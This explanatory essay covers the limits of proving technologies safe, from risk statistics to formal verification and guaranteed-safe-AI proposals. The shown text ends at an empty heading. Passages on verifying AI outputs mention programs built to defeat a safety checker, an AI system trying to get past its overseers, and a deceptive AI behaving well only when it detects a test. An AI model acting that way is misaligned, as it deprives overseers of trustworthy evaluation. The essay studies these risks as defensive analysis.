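# The difficulty of proving a technology safe, and how safety depends on many actors

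## What it means to call a technology safe

Technological safety is the study and practice of keeping machines, chemicals, structures and software from doing harm that people are unwilling to accept. Nobody has proved that any airliner, reactor or food additive will never seriously hurt someone. Engineers, regulators and courts instead judge safety from tests, calculations, the record of past use and proofs about parts of the design, each of which has limits. The maker of a technology may also be unable to determine alone whether it is safe, because the danger can depend on what other makers, users and bystanders do.

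### Hazard, risk, safety and reliability

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that draft technical standards, distinguishes between hazard, risk and safety, which people blur in everyday speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Chlorine is a hazard, and so is a flaw in a flight computer. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine poses a much greater risk next to a school than in an empty desert, although the hazard is the same.

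The guide leaves open how to combine probability with severity. Analysts usually multiply them. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) gives the example of 200 divers who each face a 0.1% chance of death, or 0.2 expected deaths in total. He also gives the standard objection that a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-ten chance of killing ten both come to one expected death, yet there are moral reasons for regarding one as worse than the other.

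The standards bodies ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Whether a technology counts as safe therefore depends on a threshold that is partly a social choice. ISO and IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". One of their own clauses is a little loose, though, and describes "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Taken literally, this would make a drug with an undiscovered lethal side effect safe until somebody discovered it. The definition based on tolerable risk seems better, because under it the drug was never safe and people were merely mistaken about it.

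A safety claim here means a statement that a technology's risk is below a stated level under stated conditions of use. The conditions matter as much as the level. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer products, ties "safe" to "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", so a manufacturer must account for foreseeable uses it did not intend, such as a child chewing the product.

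Safety is different from reliability, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product year after year, as its designers intended, while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A railway signal whose circuit breaks every week is unreliable, but it can still be safe if it turns red whenever the circuit breaks, so that trains stop. Engineers call such a design fail-safe.

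The two properties can even conflict. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse.

### Three senses of proof

People who argue over whether anyone can prove a technology safe often mean different things by "prove".

In mathematics, a proof shows that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Engineers use proof in this sense in formal verification, where they show mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a program or design meets its specification. The specification states precisely what the program or design must and must not do. The proof gives certainty only about whether these two descriptions match. In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Leveson argues that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent,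 and that no complex physical system has a complete mathematical model.

Statistical proof provides a stated level of confidence, not certainty. For example, a tester might report with 95% confidence that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 operations. Over many uses, the tester's method gives a wrong bound no more than 5% of the time, so this valve may still fail more often than reported.

Legal proof of safety is whatever a regulator or court accepts as enough for a decision. *Food Additives* (1977), part of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, defines a substance as safe when competent scientists have "a reasonable certainty" that it is not harmful in its intended use. It adds that science cannot establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty. In the lead opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 case on workplace benzene, "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and a workplace is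 unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk. Under European law, a product that conforms to the relevant published standards is presumed safe for the risks those standards cover, but authorities may still act against it if evidence of danger emerges.

Legislators can also change the standard of proof for safety. Burdock (2024) explains in *Review of the standards of proof (of safety)* that a 2022 American law raised the standard for cosmetics to reasonable certainty. Manufacturers then needed more evidence that a lipstick was safe, even though the existing evidence about it was the same as before.

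### One crash against many safe flights

A single accident disproves the claim that a technology never fails, but no number of accident-free uses can prove it, because the next use may fail. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared relying on past success to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second.

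A single crash changed Concorde's safety record. People had considered the supersonic airliner among the safest planes in the world until one crashed outside Paris in 2000, as CBS News' *Concorde Has Good Safety Record* reported that week. AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft*, a table running to the end of 2004, lists Concorde with one fatal event in about 80,000 flights. That rate, 12.5 per million, placed it nineteenth, counting from the safest aircraft. The aviation journalist David Learmount concluded that a good safety record is a judgement on the past and does not guarantee future safety.

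The clean record was always weak evidence of safety. Suppose each flight carries the same independent chance p of a fatal accident. The chance of n flights in a row without one is then (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Any higher accident rate would have made so long a clean run less than 5% likely. Even 80,000 flights without a fatal accident would have ruled out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 37 per million, so they would not have ruled out the rate of 12.5 per million.

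The crash also left the accident rate uncertain. One crash in 80,000 flights is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a rate of anywhere from about 0.3 to 70 per million flights. A single accident therefore disproves the claim that accidents never happen, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the machine is.

A safety claim that names a rate, a period and conditions of use is easier to support than a claim that a technology will never cause harm, because a finite record can provide evidence for it. In *Measure for Measure*, the statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen jet flight would be killed, excluding crime and terrorism. For domestic flights in the developed world, the chance was 1 in 13 million in the 1990s and 1 in 70 million from 2000 to 2006. For flights within the developing world, it was 1 in 2 million from 2000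 to 2006. These are strong claims, supported by records of millions of flights. The conditions need to be part of the claim because the risk in that later period was about 35 times as high on flights within the developing world as on domestic flights in the developed world.

Applying such a figure to the future assumes that future use will resemble past use. Leveson's column gives the example of someone who fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, and then does the same in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but its safety record in the desert is worthless as evidence about the mall.

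High failure rates are the easiest to measure. Feynman cites a count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets, since the count included the early failures of new designs. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. No flight record could have confirmed that estimate, because it implied only one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

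### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown dangers

These calculations assume that someone has identified the accident and can count how often it happens. Hansson examines this assumption with two examples. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel does not know where the ball will land but can work out every probability. Decision theorists call this a decision under risk, using "risk" more narrowly than engineers do. An explorer entering an unexplored jungle knows that it has tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the odds of an attack. Decision theorists call this uncertainty, because the dangers are known but their probabilities are not. The jungle probably also contains dangerous species, including microbes, that no one has ever described. The explorer does not know that these dangers exist, let alone how likely they are to cause harm.

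Hansson thinks decisions about new technology are mostly like decisions in a jungle, where the probabilities are unknown, but that risk analysts tend to treat them like roulette, where the probabilities are known. Hansson calls this the tuxedo syndrome, after the gambler's dress, and considers it dangerous because it creates an illusion of control. A single technology can move between the two situations. Crash statistics show how often the airbag in an established car model fails to release, but a redesigned model has no such statistics yet. When Hansson wrote in 2005, severe reactor accidents had been so rare that most reactor types in use had never had one, so no one could estimate the probability from past accidents.

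Unknown dangers are the hardest to reason about, because they can be invoked against anything. Hansson imagines a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better and would eventually replace the common one. Even if biologists had answered every specific worry, it would not be irrational to refuse to release it because something else might go wrong. Yet building a new bridge between Sweden and Denmark, or deciding not to build it, might also lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events. Excessive caution also has drawbacks. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, could convert all the water on Earth into more of itself. Had scientists heeded it and stopped their experiments, they might never have learned that polywater does not exist.

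Hansson therefore proposes four informal tests for when to take unknown dangers seriously. The uncertainty should be lopsided, as in the earthworm example but not the bridge example. The phenomenon should also be truly new. Physicists set aside the fear that particle accelerators would create a planet-destroying form of matter once they noted that particles of equal or higher energy already strike the Earth from space. The other two tests count against a technology if its effects have no limit in space or time, and if it disturbs a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that people may be unable to restore. The tests don't produce a number, but they help identify which technologies call for safeguards beyond those the calculations support. Hansson likewise recommends sprinklers in a factory even where the estimated chance of fire is too low to justify the expense, because the estimate leaves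 out causes of fire that nobody thought of.

### Three readings of "nobody can prove it safe"

With these distinctions in hand, the slogan turns out to cover three different claims.

It is impossible in principle to prove a technology absolutely safe, because no finite evidence covers an unlimited future and no method can list every way in which a complex system might cause an accident. The American food rule is worded slightly more cautiously, placing the impossibility "in the present state of scientific knowledge", but it is hard to see how future science could remove it, since no set of studies could cover every eater, dose and lifetime. This argument does not apply to a claim about the rate of harm under stated conditions.

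Or the speaker may mean that proof is infeasible, meaning possible in principle but far beyond anyone's time or money. Leveson's column cites an estimate that TCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, has 10^40 possible states. Checking them all is logically possible because the number is finite, but at a billion states a second it would take more than 10^23 years. Feynman made the same kind of objection to the figure of 1 in 100,000, because confirming it would take an "inordinate number of tests". Whether a proof is feasible depends on the method as well as the budget, and a proof that covers many states at once may succeed where checking them one by one would take too long.

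The remaining reading is that proof is unnecessary because a reasonable person can decide without it. Food and product law rely on this reading, as does anyone who boards an aircraft. It is the most useful reading and the easiest to abuse. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Officials took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. They spoke of a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment. Feynman replied that the seals were never designed to erode, so the erosion was a warning that nobody understood what was happening. The officials were right that they did not need proof, but they did need evidence for the limited claim they were making, and they had little.

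A critic who shows that a technology cannot be proved absolutely safe has not shown that it is dangerous, or even that its safety is unknown. Manufacturers also do not meet any safety standard by replying that nothing can ever be proved safe.

### Safety that depends on other people

A technology's safety can also depend on people other than its maker and user. When a sober driver in a well-kept car approaches a green light at the legal speed, whether it is safe to cross depends on whether the driver on the side street stops at the red one. No inspection of the first car can settle that. Hansson observes that the risks of road traffic depend largely on how motorists behave, and doubts that any technological system has a failure rate that depends on its technical parts alone.

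This kind of safety is collective because it depends on what many actors do, and none of them can secure it alone. In a safety claim, the other drivers are part of the conditions of use, and the careful driver does not control them. European product law recognises a small version of this problem. It requires assessors to consider how other products might affect the one they are assessing, where people will foreseeably use them together. Leveson sees a general trend in which individuals can no longer control the risks around them and look to government to do it.

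Good brakes and a lower speed make a collision less likely and less deadly whatever the other driver does, and they protect the other driver too. But the careful driver pays the full cost of the brakes and gets only part of the benefit. This is one reason economists who model joint risk expect people left to themselves to buy too little protection.

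## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

A mathematical proof can settle a question about a program that has too many states to check one by one, just as a proof in geometry covers every triangle without anyone drawing them all. A theorem shows that there can be no general checker, meaning a program that reads any other program and always reports correctly whether it will ever do something forbidden. Engineers have still proved substantial programs correct, although people sometimes cite this theorem as the reason nobody can prove software safe. Where testers later found faults in verified software, the theorem was not the cause.

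### Why no checker can judge every program

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, D, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, G. G would take the text of a program as input, use D to predict whether that program would halt when run on its own text, and then do the opposite, looping forever if D predicted halting and halting if D predicted looping. If G were run on its own text, D's prediction about G would be wrong, so D cannot exist.

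The halting problem also rules out a perfect safety checker for programs. For any computation M, we can write a program P that runs M inside a simulator, where M cannot affect anything outside, and does something forbidden as soon as M finishes, such as deleting a hospital's records. If M never halts, P never reaches the deletion, so P is safe exactly when M runs forever. Running a perfect safety checker on P would therefore determine whether M halts, which no algorithm can do for every M. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) uses this construction to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, even with a perfectly reliable set of control strategies written in a precise programming language.

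Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what a program does. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how it is written. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that runs forever without producing anything has the property. We can pick a program Q that lacks it and build a new program that silently simulates M and then, if M halts, behaves like Q. The new program has the property if M runs forever and lacks it if M halts, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. (If the program that runs forever lacks the property, we pick a Q that has it.) The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such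 as whether it contains the word "delete", which any text editor can check.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must decide from the code whether each may run. Opening a safe stands for the forbidden action. One program, a few lines long and easy to read, goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century, there is no such number. The program is therefore safe exactly when the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test people are likely to run, but proving it safe would also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

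Somebody may prove the conjecture next year, which would prove the program safe. The halting argument rules out a single method that works on every program, but it does not show that this program, or any other particular program, cannot be proved safe.

### Catching violations and confirming compliance

A gatekeeper that checks programs might not need to reach a verdict on every one. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, where a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the unsafe program until it opens the safe and recording the number of steps. But no rulebook can confirm every case of compliance, because a program that has run for a billion steps without opening the safe may open it on the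 next one.

Some rules are even harder to check, because evidence cannot always confirm that they have been followed or that they have been broken. One such rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer. Answering one customer doesn't show that the next will get an answer, and a customer who has waited a year may still get one tomorrow. Another is that a program's published report must not depend on a secret. Two versions of the report produced with different secrets may match so far and differ later, and if one is shorter, the missing part may be late.

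Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, it cannot certify this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can follow this reasoning and see that the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

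The problem changes if only a program's first T steps count, because the gatekeeper can then run the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Even a checker that studies the code instead must spend about T steps on some programs if it is to be always correct. This is because a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction arrives early enough for the program to act on it within the T steps, the prediction is wrong.

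The same reasoning applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but in the worst case a perfect checker needs on the order of 2^m steps. For 100 bits, enough to store about 12 characters of text, that is more than 10^30 steps, which is infeasible in practice.

These results concern the worst case. To measure how often it arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test lasting eight steps missed 30.2%, a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These percentages do not carry over to the software people use, because random strings of instructions are a poor model of it. They do show that the obstacle comes mainly from programs designed to defeat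 the checker. That is reassuring about an honest programmer's code, but much less so about code from an attacker or from an AI system that might be trying to get past its overseers.

Even then, the gatekeeper has the good option of approving only programs it can prove safe. Linux does this with small extensions to its kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Its eBPF verifier rejects any extension it cannot prove safe, including some that are harmless. In proof-carrying code, another approach, the supplier must attach a proof of safety that the user's computer can check. Both approaches require programmers to write code that can be proved safe. If they cannot do this for the Goldbach program, they can usually do without it.

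### An argument from complexity

Another impossibility argument from 2026 uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Printing the record of a million coin flips almost certainly requires a program nearly as long as the record, so its complexity is high.

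The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that any fixed formal system that proves only true statements has a limit on how complex it can prove any particular string to be. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a system could prove that some string had a complexity of more than a billion bits. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found one of this kind and print that string. But this program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof.

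*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this to AI by writing a system's input, its output and a safety policy as one long string. Hasan proves that, above some threshold, no fixed verifier can prove both that the output complies with the policy and that the string's complexity exceeds the threshold. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant outputs of high complexity.

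The conclusion does not follow, because the unprovable part of the combined statement is the part about complexity, which would be unprovable whatever the policy was. Suppose the policy is that a car must not choose a speed above 30 km/h. A checker can verify every compliant output by reading the chosen speed and comparing it with 30, however complex the camera images in the rest of the string. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. That is often good practice, but it would not help if the conclusion were right, because some compliant outputs would have no proof that the verifier could accept.

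In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young also regards the limits on specifying correct behaviour as fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast in every case. But engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems in scheduling and chip design, because the cases they meet are rarely the hardest. As with the halting problem, we can't tell from a result about all cases how hard the useful ones are.

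### Programs that people have proved correct

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system kernel) that keeps a computer's other programs apart from one another. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code, written in the programming language C, always behaves as an abstract specification requires. A computer checked every step of the proof. *seL4*, the journal version of their paper, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which a processor carries out almost directly.

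The proof shows that the code is free of whole classes of common errors. One such error is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Attackers often exploit this flaw. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports finding 160 bugs in the C code. Only 16 of these turned up in testing and student projects before verification of that code began in earnest.

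Trustworthy Systems puts the total work on seL4 at about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design and the new tools and research required, and estimates that a repeat would take fewer than ten. The group cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding conventional security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $8.7 million and provided less assurance than the proof.

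CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C code into assembly code. An ordinary compiler can translate a correct program wrongly, and the mistake would not be visible in the original code. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Xavier Leroy, 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that CompCert does not do this. CompCert may fail to translate a program, but any assembly code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes, provided that the C program contains no operation whose result the language leaves undefined.

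Neither achievement conflicts with the halting theorem, because neither team tried to verify arbitrary programs. The seL4 team designed its kernel to make a proof manageable. Programmers normally have a reason to believe that a loop will end or that a number will stay within bounds, and verification consists largely of turning such reasons into proofs.

### Bugs in verified software

Two studies tested how much protection these proofs give in practice. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested translated some valid programs wrongly.

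The errors found in CompCert were all in places that the proof did not cover. Some came from its front end, which prepared the C code for the verified part of the compiler and was itself unverified at the time. Others arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced invalid instructions. In the middle part of the compiler, which restructures and optimises the code, the researchers found bugs in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent searching, they could no longer find any wrong translations in the version then under development.

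*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault could make a defective program appear verified. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such errors are common in unverified systems of this kind.

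Both studies relied on testing, so they cannot show that the verified parts are free of bugs, and the systems in the 2017 study were research prototypes. Still, the studies' findings fit together well. The proofs removed the errors they covered, and the remaining errors were in the code around the proof, in the descriptions it relied on, and occasionally in the tools that produced it. Knowing which parts of a program have proofs therefore helps testers decide where to look for bugs.

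### From the specification to the world

Computer scientists were debating what proof can guarantee long before anyone had verified a program the size of seL4. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification could never give programs the kind of certainty that mathematicians have about theorems. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it, use it in other work and find the mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so hardly anyone would read them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted that a real system's specification would be much simpler than the program itself.

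The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Later practice has favoured Lamport. The original seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than any community of readers would willingly work through, but a small checking program can check every line. People then have to trust the checking program, which is short enough for experts to examine closely. The complaint about specifications has held up much better, because a computer can check that a program matches its specification but not that the specification matches what anyone wanted.

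In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process whose behavior depends on electricity, heat and the quality of the chip. No deduction from axioms can establish what a physical object will do, so Fetzer thought the idea of verifying a running program confused the program with the algorithm.

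Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, responded with an angry letter saying the article distorted what people working on verification were trying to do. They did not dispute that a proof about a program leaves out the hardware. Other researchers worked to narrow that gap. By 1989, a team at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, had verified a stack of components from a compiler down to the design of a microprocessor, proving each layer correct against the layer below. The proofs still ended at a description of the chip, as Fetzer's argument implies they must, but a logic diagram leaves much less room for unexpected behavior than the informal manual of a programming language.

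A proof about a running system depends on assumptions, and these can be written down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* presents such a list as an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a few specific assumptions instead of searching thousands of lines of code for errors. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later proofs for some processors cover the binary code that the machine runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, but the hardware still does. The processor flaw Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, allowed ordinary programs on many chips to read the kernel's memory, and no proof about the kernel's C code could have ruled that out. The seL4 developers advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

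Users can also misunderstand what the proof covers. Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* warns that people who download seL4 may not have a verified version, because the proofs do not cover every configuration. Somebody can also build an insecure system on a verified kernel, for instance by giving one program access to another's memory at startup.

A program can do exactly what its specification requires and people can still die. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Reversing the engines' thrust in flight would be disastrous, so the designers had allowed it only once the aircraft's weight pressed down on both main landing legs. One leg touched down about nine seconds after the other, so braking started late, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. The software worked as its designers had specified,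 so a proof of its correctness would not have prevented the accident.

Engineers call checking a specification against people's needs validation, and distinguish it from verification. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, sums up verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

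### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed to close part of this gap by also modelling the surrounding world mathematically. They were worried about AI systems that might be more capable than their testers, and pointed out that testers can miss serious failures and that a deceptive system might behave well only while it detects a test. They wanted quantitative guarantees like those regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants.

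Their scheme needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable and so can cover outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and not just the system's outputs. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or at least proves a bound on the probability that it does not.

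*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. An uninterpretable simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no specific world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The paper ranks specifications in a similar way, from none at all to a complete account of everything humans might want in every context.

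For narrow systems, the lower and middle levels of these rankings are familiar engineering. A designer can specify that a drone must stay inside a region or that a robot must not collide with anything, and can model the relevant physics well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for a general system, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their life, so the designer would have to model an enormous amount of the world. The designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

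*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, concludes that formal verification scales badly to AI systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for those properties.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticises the proposal more sharply. The speaker, who maintained the widely used testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks that its advocates promise too much. Even a small AI model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The proposal also only shifts the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers are plausible and why they would or would not arise.

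The speaker's example is a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should first prove each sequence safe for humans. The speaker thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Such time estimates have become hard to defend now that AI speeds up research, but proving a sequence harmless does require a theory of what sequences do in the human body, and biologists are not yet close to a complete one.

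Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the worry that the world is too complex to model, and they offer several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by a known amount. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most 1 in 1,000 at each step. The probability that the system stays safe in the real world should then be at least about 90% over 100 steps, but only at least about 37% over 1,000. The reply is sound, but it depends on knowing the error rate, which may be the hardest thing to know in new situations. Someone has to estimate that rate, and any error in the estimate carries over into the guarantee.

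They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. Such a system could manage with a model that is good along the path it intends to take and poor everywhere else, while a safety guarantee has to cover every path to harm. The system's model might also be in a form that no person could read or check.

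Their remaining reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. This is the best of the three, and the experience with seL4 supports it, since critics can challenge a written assumption. It justifies building world models, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee without stating the assumptions. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through the observations, the evaluation of plans or the way a system carries them out. The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

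### What cheaper proofs change

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for releasing powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers. The programme has since changed considerably. In November 2025 its director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the part that would have trained special AI models for the task, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

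Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million for training models into tools for modelling and proof, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Teams can now apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build verified security products, which a separate group of experts then attacks, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The programme, which ends in 2027, has not produced a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system, and that is no longer its main aim.

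Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because its specifications are comparatively clear and verified software has already worked well there. From 2012 to 2017, engineers in a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA built verified flight software, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The method was held back mostly by the difficulty of finding proofs, which AI has greatly reduced. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing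 a compressed file always returns the original data.

An untrustworthy AI system can write these proofs, since a small trusted program checks each one and rejects it if any step is wrong. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would have the patience for such proofs, which was true of people but does not apply to AI systems. The 25 person-years spent on a kernel are therefore a poor guide to how much human work verification will take from now on.

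The zlib theorem also shows how a proof can leave out something important. A program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the same property, because "decompressing" the copy would return the original data. Users would notice this omission because the files would not shrink. But an AI system that searches for any program satisfying a specification may find one that does so in a way the specification's author never considered, and in a power grid or a medical device the omission may be harder to notice. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become plentiful, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of the programme aims to help people write and examine these. AI can also help by looking for cases in which a specification permits something its authors would reject.

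The missing requirement is easy to add for a file compressor, but a requirement about harm to people also depends on someone deciding how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count when they conflict. Ammann's thesis lists these among the programme's open questions and proposes that the people affected deliberate over them.

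## How much testing a safety claim needs

Testing can catch problems that a specification leaves out, because a machine in real use meets conditions its designers never wrote down. But tests cover only the cases tried, so a tester who has seen no failures still has to work out how low a failure rate the tests support.

### The rule of three

The calculation that put an upper limit on Concorde's accident rate before its crash works for any machine that has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

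If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000, so showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, because the bound becomes 4.6/n. Failures also increase the number of trials needed, since the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

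If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a certain severe reaction, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. But if it actually affects one in 10,000, the chance that none of the 3,000 patients has it is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%, so the trial would probably miss it. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the researchers would need about 30,000 patients, and a single case might be a coincidence. If ten million people later took the drug, about 1,000 of them would have the reaction. Trials can miss reactions this rare, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after licensing them.

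Good products can also fail the test. A machine that fails exactly as often as the claim allows has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the rate the claim allows.

### A billion hours without a failure

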